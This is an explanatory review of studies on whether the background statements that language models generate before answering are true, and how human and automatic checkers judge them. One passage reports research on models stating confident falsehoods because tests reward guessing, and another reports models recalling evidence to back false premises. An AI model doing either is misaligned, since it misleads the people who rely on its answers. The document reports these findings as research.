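# Is the background knowledge a language model generates true, and does its truth predict a correct answer?

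## How models generate background knowledge and use it to answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word (a token). Training on huge amounts of text stores a good deal of information about the world in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but retrieving that information can be difficult. Since about 2020, researchers have found that a model often answers a question better if it first writes a few sentences of relevant background knowledge, called generated statements, and then uses them to answer. The model writes these statements without consulting a search engine or encyclopedia, so they may well be false, and the model may then base its answer on a false statement.

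*Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) includes an example that shows the procedure at its best. The researchers asked Unicorn, a model for commonsense questions, whether the sentence "Part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others" is true. Golfers want as few strokes as possible, but Unicorn answered yes with the maximum score of 1.00. When the researchers added "The player with the lowest score wins" before the question, Unicorn answered no, again with a score of 1.00.

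The extra sentence came from a different model, OpenAI's GPT-3, so here GPT-3 is the generator and Unicorn is the answering model. One model can also do both jobs. GPT-3 scored 9.0 percentage points higher on a test of everyday numbers when it was given statements it had written itself. This is a little odd, because the statements added no information from outside the model.

### Self-talk

Shwartz, West and colleagues developed the earlier of the two founding methods in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (2020). One of their examples is a puzzle that mentions an internship, and the task is to decide which of two graduates, Brett or Ian, found a job less quickly.

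The generator reads the puzzle followed by the opening of a question, such as "What is the purpose of". The researchers wrote a short list of these openings for each type of task. The generator completes each opening five times, adding at most six tokens, and produces questions such as "What is the purpose of the internship?" For each completed question, it then continues a matching answer opening, here "The purpose of the internship is to", ten times, adding at most ten tokens each time. One question opening can therefore yield up to fifty answers, minus any malformed ones. The method discards the questions and keeps the answers as short statements, which Shwartz and colleagues call clarifications, such as "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs."

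Next the answering model scores every combination of a choice and a clarification. The score is the average loss per token over the combined text:

$$CE(t_1 \dots t_n) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

A low loss means that the model assigns the text a high probability. The method scores each answer choice by its lowest loss with any clarification, then picks the choice with the lowest score. The scores for the choices "Brett" and "Ian" can therefore come from different clarifications.

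Shwartz and colleagues chose question openings that tended to produce accurate answers (the models were good at definitions and bad at causes and times), and they sampled conservatively, also to improve accuracy. But they did not train question or answer generation for accuracy, and the procedure does not check whether a given clarification is correct.

The method improved accuracy on four of six benchmarks, covering cause and effect, the timing of events, social situations and physical know-how. On PIQA, the physical benchmark, the best self-talk setup scored 69.5%, against 63.4% for the same answering model alone. Accuracy barely changed on WinoGrande, the source of the Brett and Ian puzzle (54.8% to 55.1%), and fell from 34.0% to 26.9% on CommonsenseQA, a set of general five-choice questions. These GPT-2-era models were weak by present standards, but the drop shows that added background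 can lower accuracy.

### Generated knowledge prompting

Liu and colleagues dropped the fixed openings. Their prompt, the text given to the generator, contains a one-line instruction, five human-written demonstrations, and the new question. Each demonstration pairs a question with a useful statement. For "penguins have [blank] wings" the statement is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." The researchers avoided "Penguins have two wings" because they wanted a premise from which the answer follows, not the answer itself. GPT-3 may not always have followed that pattern.

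GPT-3 then writes 20 statements per question, each up to 64 tokens long, and the researchers discard repeats and blanks. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, the true-or-false benchmark that contains the golf question, they use only five statements but allow longer ones. On QASC, a set of grade-school science questions, accuracy levelled off at 20 statements and began to decline with more.

The answering model reads the question once without help and once with each statement in front of it. Write $q_0$ for the bare question, $q_m$ for the question with statement number $m$ attached, and $p(a \mid q_m)$ for the probability that the model gives to choice $a$, scaled so that the choices sum to 1. The prediction is

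$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{0 \le m \le M}\ p(a \mid q_m)$$

The method finds the highest probability each choice reaches under any version of the question, then picks the choice for which this probability is highest. The selected statement is the one that produced that probability. If the bare question produced it, the model answers without a statement.

Suppose the question is whether a bat is a mammal or a bird, and the generator has written three statements. The statements and numbers below are invented.

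| What the answering model reads | Mammal | Bird |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "Bats are active at night." | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "Bats feed their young on milk." | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| "Every animal that flies is a bird." | 0.07 | 0.93 |

"Mammal" peaks at 0.85 and "bird" at 0.93, so the model answers "bird". The selected statement is the only false one of the three. Unaided, the model would have been right, which makes this a misleading statement: its addition turns a right prediction into a wrong one. The golf sentence did the reverse and is a rectifying statement. (Both golf scores round to 1.00, so the sentence can only have beaten the bare question by a margin too small for two decimals.)

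If the 0.93 were lowered to 0.80 and nothing else changed, the answer would become "mammal", based on the statement about milk. The answer would change even though the false statement is still just as false, because the rule uses only the answering model's confidence after reading each statement. Truth can affect the answer indirectly if true statements tend to produce more confidence than false ones, but this has to be checked because it doesn't follow from the formula.

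Averaging would have given the right answer to the bat question, since "mammal" averages 0.52 over the four rows and "bird" 0.48. But in Liu and colleagues' tests on QASC, averaging did slightly worse than the peak rule, scoring 56.26% against 58.32%, and multiplying the probabilities scored 55.94%. One plausible reason is that many of the 20 statements contribute nothing, so averaging dilutes the effect of the one that matters.

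The overall gains were large for T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model that had no training on the tasks. Its accuracy rose from 64.05% to 72.47% on NumerSense (where the model fills in a missing number word), from 39.89% to 47.26% on CommonsenseQA, and from 44.89% to 55.00% on QASC. Models already trained on the task gained less; one went from 76.74% to 80.33% on QASC.

The content of the statements clearly matters on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell from 39.89% to 21.79% when Liu and colleagues used random sentences from GPT-3. They also gave T5 the facts from which each QASC question was built, and it reached 76.89% on the development questions, against 58.32% with generated statements. This comparison can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of fit to the question, because the facts are both true and perfectly on topic, and each pair of them fully answers its question.

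### Reasoning models do it unprompted

Both methods need a person to design the request for knowledge. So does the method in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022), which has models recite relevant material from memory before answering. The paper reported gains for three models on three question sets. Current reasoning models don't need such a request because developers train them, largely on mathematics and code, to write at length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace.

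Recalled facts are a recognisable part of these traces. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits traces into steps and uses the label "Fact" for laws, definitions and constants that come from the model's parameters rather than from the question or an earlier step. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorted a reasoning model's internal activity and found a similar category, with typical phrases such as "I remember that". In the mathematical traces of *Thought Anchors* (2025), 20.1% of sentences were classed as fact retrieval, but that category also includes details repeated from the problem, so the share of real recall must be lower.

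In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) describe a case where recalled facts seem to help a model answer correctly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and arrived at the correct answer, Birendra. The researchers then extracted the facts from the reasoning trace, removed the one that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king. They call this effect factual priming, meaning that related facts make the wanted fact easier to retrieve.

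Models score higher across whole benchmarks when they write a trace before answering. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA without any documents to consult. It scored 45.2% when they forced it to skip the trace and 60.1% when they let it write one. Adding the words "think step-by-step" raised the score by only another 1.1 points, and by only 0.7 for the much stronger GPT-5.2, so models now get most of the benefit without this prompt. The facts in the trace don't account for the whole 15-point gain, because a trace also contains plans, candidate answers and second thoughts, and writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers.

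Models also recall facts to support false conclusions. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, gave models questions with a claim built into them. When a model went on to endorse the claim, it recalled supporting evidence in its trace, whether the claim was true or false.

It is also harder to tell which statements a reasoning model's answer depends on. Under the peak rule, each prediction rests on a single identifiable statement, but a reasoning trace may contain dozens, with no record of which ones the answer used. Lee and colleagues tried to trace this dependence by linking each step to the steps it draws on. In reasoning models, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4% carried through to a wrong one. These figures cover inference errors in general, as judged by another model, and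 not only errors in recalled facts. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a false statement in a trace caused a wrong answer.

### Truth, relevance, help and the right answer

The golf sentence was true, on topic and useful, and the answer after it was right. These four properties often don't occur together, but they are easy to confuse when they do.

A statement is factual if it is true of the world. The instructions Liu and colleagues gave their human judges allow for rare exceptions, so "A human hand has four fingers and a thumb" counts as factual even though some hands differ. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors, in which the output departs from the prompt or the context. A statement that matches a false passage is faithful to the passage but not factual.

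A statement counts as relevant if it is on the topic of the question or shares a main concept with it. For example, the claim that every flying animal is a bird is relevant to the bat question, even though it is false.

A statement is helpful if a person judges that it supports the correct answer, directly or through a chain of reasoning. "Arachnids have eight legs" helps with a question about spiders without mentioning them. "A game of chess has two outcomes" is harmful if the answer is three. Neutral statements fall in between, and they can be true and on topic without helping at all. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question is how many toes a certain sloth has on each limb, and the statement is that the sloth is a mammal and that mammals have four limbs.

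The last property, a correct final answer, is a property of the answering model, not the statement. A statement can change the model's answer from wrong to right even if a person sees no help in it, and human raters found many such statements among self-talk's clarifications.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, and OpenAI's piece of the same title stresses that the model produces them confidently. A generated statement is therefore a hallucination if it is false and the model presents it as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors partly by how models are tested. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so training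 towards high scores favours guessing. They also argue statistically that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Training text contains plenty of evidence for the number of wings on a bird and very little for an obscure date, so how often generated background knowledge is true should vary a lot with the kind of question. A guess stated as fact could also score well under a rule based only on confidence.

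The first of two quantities to measure is the share of checked statements that are true. This share depends on whether the check covers the full set of 20 statements or only the selected ones, which have already passed a filter.

The other measure is the link between truth and success, which can be calculated from the statements or from the answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each resting on one statement, and 800 of the statements are true. If the model answers correctly 60% of the time after a true statement and 30% of the time after a false one, the gap is 30 points. Of the 540 right answers, 480 (89%) rest on a true statement, as do 320 (70%) of the 460 wrong ones. Calculated this way, the gap is only 19 points for the same data. Converting one pair of percentages into the other requires the overall share of true statements, so readers can't do it if a study reports only the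 link.

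## Choosing statements and having people judge whether they are true

To measure how often generated statements are true, researchers must choose which statements to judge, how much text each label covers, what counts as true, and who the judges are. Each of these choices can shift the result by ten percentage points or more for the same model output.

### Which statements go into the sample

A sample can cover all the statements a model writes, only the selected ones, or only the selected ones that changed the prediction. Both founding studies used the last and narrowest option.

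Shwartz and colleagues asked people to judge only clarifications that had turned a wrong prediction into a right one. They sampled up to 50 for each combination of five tasks and ten knowledge sources. Some combinations must have produced far fewer than 50. For the original GPT on CommonsenseQA, the published shares are 100% relevant, 80% correct and 80% helpful, which would fit a sample as small as five. The judges also skipped the truth question for any clarification they couldn't understand, so gibberish doesn't lower the share judged correct.

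Liu and colleagues took up to 50 selected statements each from NumerSense and QASC, for a total of at most 100. Each statement had either changed T5's answer from wrong to right (rectifying) or from right to wrong (misleading). If 80 of 100 sampled statements are true, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and it is wider for the rectifying or the misleading statements alone.

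An invented example shows how much the choice of statements matters. Suppose a model writes 20 statements for each of 1,000 questions, each answer is based on one selected statement, and someone checks whether each selected statement is true.

| Effect of adding the statement | Statements | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer becomes right | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Right answer becomes wrong | 40 | 16 | 40% |
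| No change | 840 | 630 | 75% |

A study that samples only rectifying statements, as Shwartz and colleagues did, would find that 95% are true. Sampling all the changes, as Liu and colleagues did, would give 81% (130 of 160). Of all selected statements, 76% are true, and the share could be different for the 19,000 or so statements that the model wrote but didn't select.

The 81% also depends on how well the method works. If the same 160 changes had split evenly into 80 improvements and 80 failures, with the same truth rates in each group, the combined share would be 68%. A generator can therefore look more truthful just because its statements more often change answers for the better. Liu and colleagues also checked some non-selected statements and found them slightly less factual than the selected ones, so their main sample probably slightly overstates how factual GPT-3's full output is.

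A random sample avoids this problem. *ArT* (Wang and Zhao, 2021) tested a method that picks out key phrases in a question and has a model complete sentences about them, such as "The main function of [phrase] is". For each of two benchmarks, two judges rated 100 statements chosen at random, regardless of their effect on the answer. This design is better for describing what a model writes, but it is poor for studying misleading statements because a random sample of 100 may contain only a few.

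Cao and Jiang (2024), in *Knowledge Generation for Zero-shot Knowledge-based VQA*, worked with questions about pictures, where the answering model reads several statements at once instead of a single selected one. They sampled 40 questions on which the added statements had changed whether the answer was correct, then took five statements for each. These 200 statements carry less information than 200 unrelated ones would, because all five statements for a question depend on the same automatic description of the picture, and an error in that description may make several of them wrong.

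### Sentence, fact or whole trace

Even a short statement can contain more than one fact. GPT-3 generated a statement for the answering model that eight plus eight is sixteen, "which is larger than fifteen". A judge has to check both the sum and the comparison, and a single label of "false" would not show which was wrong.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, check long AI-written research reports one sentence at a time. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the whole sentence gets that label. They don't split sentences into separate facts because splitting introduces mistakes. For example, a fact can lose its subject or an important qualification.

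*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) splits AI answers to political questions into pieces, then keeps only claims that make sense on their own, are specific enough to check, contain one assertion and preserve the original meaning.

For reasoning traces the unit matters much more, because a trace may contain dozens of facts. Suppose 95% of a model's facts are true, each trace contains five, and errors are independent. The share of clean traces, those with no false fact, is

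$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If 95% of a model's facts are true and errors are independent, 60% of traces with ten facts contain no false fact. With twenty facts per trace, this drops to 36%, so almost two thirds of traces contain at least one false fact.

Errors usually aren't independent, though. A model that misplaces one king in a list of kings will probably misplace the next one too. The share of five-fact traces with no errors can be anywhere from 75%, if every error falls in a different trace, to 95%, if all the errors fall in the same few traces.

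Wilde and colleagues' results allow a rough check on real answers because they give both units for the same answers. Their models could search the web, so the figures don't measure recall from memory, and an AI judge did the labelling. The last column below is a calculation that assumes independent errors and answers of average length.

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim | Expected if independent |
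|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% | 11% |

All four models had fewer answers with at least one false claim than we would expect if errors were independent. False claims clustering in the same answers would explain this, and differences in answer length probably contribute. The models' ranking also depends on whether we count claims or answers. Claude had the highest share of false claims, but Grok had the highest share of answers with at least one because it made more claims per answer.

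The share of true facts is the natural measure of a generator. A study of how false facts affect the final answer, such as Gekhman and colleagues' work on reasoning traces, also needs to label each whole trace as clean or hallucinated, because each trace has only one final answer. Long traces have more chances to contain an error, so comparing clean traces with hallucinated ones partly compares short traces with long ones.

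### What counts as true

Shwartz and colleagues asked their judges whether a clarification was "factually correct or likely true", so a judge could accept one without being sure of it. Liu and colleagues asked whether a statement was "(mostly) factually correct", which allows for small errors in the statement.

"Likely true" allows for missing information. Many self-talk clarifications are about invented people. In one puzzle, Carson is at a friend's house and decides to play video games, and GPT-2 adds that he first had to get his mother's permission. Judges can't check this, so they can only say whether it is plausible given the story. Other clarifications in the same sample are ordinary claims about the world, such as a definition of "zoo", so the share of clarifications judged "correct" mixes truth with plausibility.

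"Mostly" allows for exceptions. Commonsense knowledge consists largely of generalisations, and a judge who rejected every generalisation with an exception would reject nearly all of it. But nobody has set a limit on how many exceptions are acceptable. GPT-3's statements include "People who have servants are rich" and "People who help others are usually happier", where "usually" makes the second claim more likely to be true and harder to refute.

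Even the worked examples in the instructions can be disputed. Liu and colleagues tell their judges that "A rectangle is a shape with two equal sides" is not factual, because a rectangle has four sides. The statement is wrong as a definition but arguably true as a description, since a rectangle has two pairs of equal sides. The judge has to guess which way to read it.

Vague quantities cause similar trouble for professional fact-checkers. Wilde and colleagues give the example of a claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Fact-checkers can agree on what each government has said and still disagree about whether that supports "most".

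Some statements are true or false only in context. "The player with the lowest score wins" is true of golf and false of basketball, so a judge who doesn't see the question can't label it properly. A statement about who holds an office may be true when the model writes it but false by the time a judge checks it. Wilde and colleagues therefore show judges the prompt, the full response and the date the model wrote it.

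Judges can't always verify a statement. In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) allowed for this when they scored background passages for questions and conversations. A passage scores 2 if reliable evidence confirms every sentence, 1 if at least one sentence remains unverified but nothing is wrong, and 0 if any sentence contains an error. They searched Google for each sentence and used the top Wikipedia page as evidence, so a true sentence about something Wikipedia doesn't cover could easily be marked unverified.

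Unverifiable claims can make up a large share of what a model generates. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audits 20,092 claims on 2,010 subjects from an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory. The share of claims confirmed as true fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more obscure. The share shown to be false stayed under 2% throughout, and the rest were unverifiable. Counting unverifiable claims as false would give an error rate of 44% for the most obscure subjects.

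The paper concludes that the model generates more claims there that can't be checked against outside evidence, not more false ones. The data don't establish this, because nobody knows how many of the unverifiable claims are false. The share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Models probably also make more mistakes on subjects with little written about them, and those subjects are also the hard ones to check.

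Studies that use only two labels differ in how they classify doubtful cases. Wilde and colleagues tell judges to reserve "false" for clear contradictions and to mark ambiguous claims as true. Huang and colleagues start with three labels (supported, inconclusive and contradictory), but merge the last two into "unsupported" when they score automatic checkers. Suppose evidence confirms 70 of 100 statements, contradicts 10 and leaves 20 open. The share of acceptable statements is 90% under Wilde and colleagues' rule, 70% under Huang and colleagues' rule, and 87.5% if a study drops the open cases.

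Another problem is that averaging a three-level scale hides how many statements were judged rational. Wang and Zhao's judges gave each statement −1 for irrational, 0 for meaningless or 1 for rational, and the published result is the mean. On COPA, a benchmark about causes and effects, their method scored 0.32. This could mean that 32% of the statements were rational and the rest meaningless, or that 66% were rational and 34% irrational.

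### Who judges, and how far they agree

Shwartz and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had to live in the US, the UK or Canada and have a 99% approval rate over at least 5,000 earlier tasks. Three of them judged each clarification, and the majority decided. Liu and colleagues used two experts in natural language processing instead.

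Both studies report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of statements on which the judges agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected if each judge kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. The correction is needed because two judges who both say "true" most of the time will often agree even if they haven't read the statements. The table gives two invented cases, each with two judges and 100 statements. In both, the disagreements split evenly, so the two judges say "true" equally often.

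| | Mostly true statements | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges say true | 70 | 40 |
| Both judges say false | 10 | 40 |
| The judges disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.60 |

In the left column, each judge calls 80% of the statements true, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The judges disagree equally often in both columns, but kappa is much lower where most statements are true. A difference in kappa between two studies may therefore come partly from the mix of statements.

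Shwartz and colleagues report a kappa of 0.43, and Liu and colleagues report 0.57. Both count as moderate on the usual scale. But the 0.43 covers every question Shwartz and colleagues asked, including whether the text was grammatical and on topic. They also report raw agreement between pairs of workers by category, which ranged from 92.26% for whether a clarification question was completely impossible to understand to 60.41% for whether the answer was factually correct.

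The workers agreed least on factual correctness, the judgment that matters here, and their agreement was poor. If they chose between yes and no, chance agreement was at least 50%, so kappa for factual correctness was at most (0.604 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.21. That is about half the overall kappa of 0.43, so the overall figure overstates how reliable the truth labels were. Liu and colleagues don't report agreement on factuality separately, so it may also be well below their overall 0.57.

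Later studies used other kinds of judges. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), two people with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant field judged 958 claims from two AI systems. They first decided whether a claim was worth checking, then whether it was factual given a survey article and some search results. Strictly, this measures whether the supplied text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Even on which claims were worth checking, the judges' agreement reached a kappa of only 0.43 in the best field, physical sciences and mathematics.

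| Study | Judges | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shwartz and colleagues | Three crowd workers | Rectifying clarifications | 0.43, all questions |
| Liu and colleagues | Two language-processing experts | Selected statements that changed the prediction | 0.57, all questions |
| Chen and colleagues | Three annotators who knew the tasks | 400 samples, 20% of them judged more than once | 0.61, average |
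| Cao and Jiang | Two annotators | 200 statements on 40 questions | 0.67, average of four criteria |
| *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* | Two graduates per field | 958 scientific claims | 0.57, factuality in the best field |
| Wilde and colleagues | Specialists with fact-checking experience | About 300 political claims | 0.39, factuality alone |

Wilde and colleagues use Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement in the same project was 0.83 on classifying sources and 0.72 on political neutrality, which might seem more subjective than truth. Wilde and colleagues conclude from the judges' written reasons that most disagreements about truth were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. Senior experts settled the disputed cases.

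Two judges who share a misconception can agree and both be wrong, so measuring their accuracy requires claims already known to be true or false. Huang and colleagues hid such claims among the ones they asked experts to check. The experts were PhD students, who each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. They received an AI-written report on each question and kept the three reports they felt most confident about. They knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

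The experts labelled only 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%) correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the claims, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification. The experts missed between 33 and 56 of these 120, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they mislabelled. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, although the experts had no way of knowing how many claims contained errors.

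Research reports are much harder to check than statements about golf or rectangles, so the 60.8% figure shouldn't be applied to commonsense knowledge. It does show that research experience in the right field isn't enough to make a label reliable.

The experts did much better in the next round, when they saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons and could revise their own labels. They corrected 32 of their 56 mistakes and changed 4 of their 87 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy to 80.4%. After two more rounds with stronger agents, it reached 90.9%. The whole benchmark of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or roughly 25 minutes per claim.

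In that first review, the expert and the agent had both been wrong on 16 hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of them. When people check generated statements this way, an AI assistant won't help them find errors it shares with the generator.

### What labelling errors do to a comparison

Judges' mistakes can make the difference in truth between statements behind right and wrong answers look smaller than it is. Suppose 80% of the statements behind right answers are true, compared with 40% of those behind wrong answers, and judges label any statement correctly 80% of the time. Of every 100 statements behind right answers, they would label 64 of the 80 true ones and 4 of the 20 false ones as true, for a total of 68. Of every 100 behind wrong answers, they would label 32 of the 40 true ones and 12 of the 60 false ones as true, for a total of 44. The measured gap would be 24 percentage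 points, although the actual gap is 40.

An accuracy of 80% is realistic for the early studies. If the crowd workers made independent mistakes, equally often on true and false statements, pairwise agreement of 60.41% implies a single worker was right about 73% of the time. A majority of three such workers would be right about 82% of the time.

Judges may also be better at recognising true statements than at catching false ones. Write $s$ for the share of true statements that they label true, $c$ for the share of false statements that they label false, and $p$ for the real share of true statements. The share that appears true is

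$$p_{\text{seen}} = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $c = 0.6$, the same two groups appear to be 84% and 62% true. The gap shrinks to 22 points, and both groups now look more truthful than they are. If hidden known-answer claims supply estimates of $s$ and $c$, a researcher can solve the equation for $p$ and undo the distortion:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{seen}} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This works only if the known-answer claims are about as hard to judge as the real ones.

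Judges' mistakes affect whole traces more than single facts. If judges label each fact correctly 95% of the time, a trace with five true facts has a 77% chance of getting five "true" labels. The mistakes would put almost a quarter of such traces in the hallucinated group.

Random errors like these make a real difference look smaller, but errors that depend on whether the answer was right can create a difference where none exists. Suppose 60% of the statements behind both right and wrong answers are true, and the judges know which answers are right. If they accept a fifth of the false statements behind right answers and reject a fifth of the true ones behind wrong answers, 68% of the statements behind right answers will appear true, compared with 48% of those behind wrong answers.

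For this reason, Liu and colleagues didn't tell their experts whether a statement had rectified or misled the prediction, and Cao and Jiang copied this precaution. It is only a partial safeguard, because the same experts also judged whether each statement was helpful, which required knowing the correct answer. An expert who sees a statement pointing to a wrong answer can easily guess how it affected the prediction. A stricter design would have one group judge truth, seeing the question but not its answer, and another group judge helpfulness.

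Shwartz and colleagues did not keep this separation when they examined clarifications that had made a right prediction wrong. They sampled up to 25 per task and sorted them by hand into eight types of error, knowing that all of them had done harm. "Factually incorrect" and "irrelevant" were separate types, so a clarification that was both could be counted under only one. Another type, "correct", meant that the clarification had led to a different answer that was also acceptable. For example, when a question asked what people feel when falling in love, the clarification "Suffering from unrequited love" led the model to choose suffering over happiness. The share of harmful clarifications labelled "correct" therefore doesn't measure how many were true, and it can't be compared with the crowd workers' figure for the useful ones.

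## Checking statements automatically

Huang and colleagues' experts needed roughly 25 minutes to check each claim. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning traces for each of 2,000 questions. Checking even one fact per trace at the experts' pace would have taken more than 80,000 hours, so Gekhman and colleagues had a language model check the facts. Their results therefore depend on how often that model makes mistakes and on which statements it gets wrong.

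Most automatic checkers extract single facts from a text, drop those that only repeat the question, and search for evidence on each remaining fact. They then use the evidence to label each fact as supported, refuted or unresolved, and combine the labels.

### Extracting the facts

Many sentences in a reasoning trace make no claim that can be checked. To test their checker, ReasonDiag, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026, *When the Chain Breaks*) split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, of which only 1,171 made a checkable claim. Many of the others announced a plan or commented on progress.

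Gekhman and colleagues prompt for complete sentences that state a specific piece of information and make sense on their own, such as "Neil Armstrong was born on August 5, 1930." The name "Marie Curie" alone doesn't qualify, nor does a remark about what the user wants to know.

The extractor is itself a language model, so it may correct a mistake while copying it. If the trace puts the freezing point of water at 10 degrees and the extractor writes zero, the error disappears before the check begins. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore instructs the extractor to copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong or contradict each other. Extractors can also split facts badly or add false claims. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 sets of claims that a small model extracted from medical answers. In 12 sets, the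 model had broken one fact into several, which gives that fact extra weight in any average. A more serious error, inventing claims that weren't in the answer, occurred in only about 6% of cases.

A second prompt removes facts that only restate the question, so that a trace gets no credit for repeating a true premise. It keeps any fact that adds something new.

A third prompt filters out statements that already give the answer, a problem called answer leakage. Such a statement is true exactly when the answer is right, so keeping it would make truth predict success by definition. In the Nepal example, the filter should remove the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, but it can keep a statement about him that doesn't settle the question. Gekhman and colleagues ran this filter once with the correct answer and once with the model's own answer, because a trace that goes wrong leaks a wrong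 answer.

### Comparing each sentence with evidence

CONNER, the evaluation framework that Chen and colleagues published in 2023, uses whole sentences instead of extracted facts. For each sentence it retrieves passages, mainly from Wikipedia. An entailment model, which compares two texts, then estimates how likely it is that a passage supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. With $s_i$ for sentence $i$, $e_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th passage retrieved for it, and NLI for the estimated probability of support, the factuality score is

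$$S_{\text{fact}} = \min_{i}\ \max_{j}\ \text{NLI}(s_i, e_{i,j})$$

Each sentence gets the highest score among its passages, and the text gets the lowest score among its sentences. Here is an invented example with two passages per sentence.

| Sentence | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bats are mammals." | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| "They feed their young on milk." | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
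| "They have feathers on their wings." | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The minimum is 0.08, so the text counts as almost certainly unsupported. The mean is 0.65, which suggests that about two-thirds of the text is sound. If the first two sentences were also false and scored 0.08, the mean would drop to 0.08 but the minimum would stay the same. CONNER allows either rule. The minimum suits a user who can't tolerate any error, while the mean is closer to the share of true statements.

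Both halves of the formula can magnify a checker's mistakes. Suppose the entailment model wrongly classifies 2% of irrelevant passages as support. With ten passages per sentence and independent errors, a false sentence has an 18% chance of passing. If the checker also fails to find support for 10% of true sentences, then under the minimum rule a text of ten true sentences would pass only 35% of the time.

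Chen and colleagues compared CONNER's scores with human ratings of 320 texts for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Three language models had written some of the texts, and a retrieval system called DPR had supplied the others. The comparison uses Somers' D, which measures whether two rankings agree. Take every pair of texts that people rated differently. Count the pairs that the checker puts in the same order as the people, subtract the pairs it puts in the opposite order, and divide by the total:

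$$D = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{opposite order}}{\text{all pairs with different human ratings}}$$

For instance, if people rate three texts 2, 1 and 0 and the checker scores them 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, it orders two pairs correctly and one wrongly, so D is 1/3. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

| Source of the text | CONNER | Best entailment baseline |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.65 | 0.23 |
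| FLAN-T5 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.38 |

If no scores tie, a D of 0.66 means the checker orders 83% of the pairs correctly, and a D of 0.27 means it orders about 64% correctly. Random ordering would get 50% right. The weakest entailment baseline had a D of 0.18.

The baselines compared each text with a reference passage that people had chosen, so a true sentence about something outside that passage would get no support. CONNER's advantage therefore probably comes largely from retrieving more evidence. Its scores also agree with the human raters' partly because both scored each text by its worst sentence and used Wikipedia as evidence.

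Somers' D depends only on the order of the scores. If a checker halved all its scores, D would stay the same, but the texts would seem far less factual than they are. A high D is therefore a reason to trust CONNER's ranking of texts, but it doesn't show that the percentages of factual text CONNER reports are accurate.

### Searching the web, and abstaining

Gekhman and colleagues gave each statement separately to Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. The possible labels were correct, incorrect, unknown (the evidence is inconclusive) and "illegal" (the statement makes no sense without more context). The last two are abstentions. But they instructed the model to answer "incorrect" if it found no evidence at all, so a true statement that no web page mentions can be labelled a hallucination.

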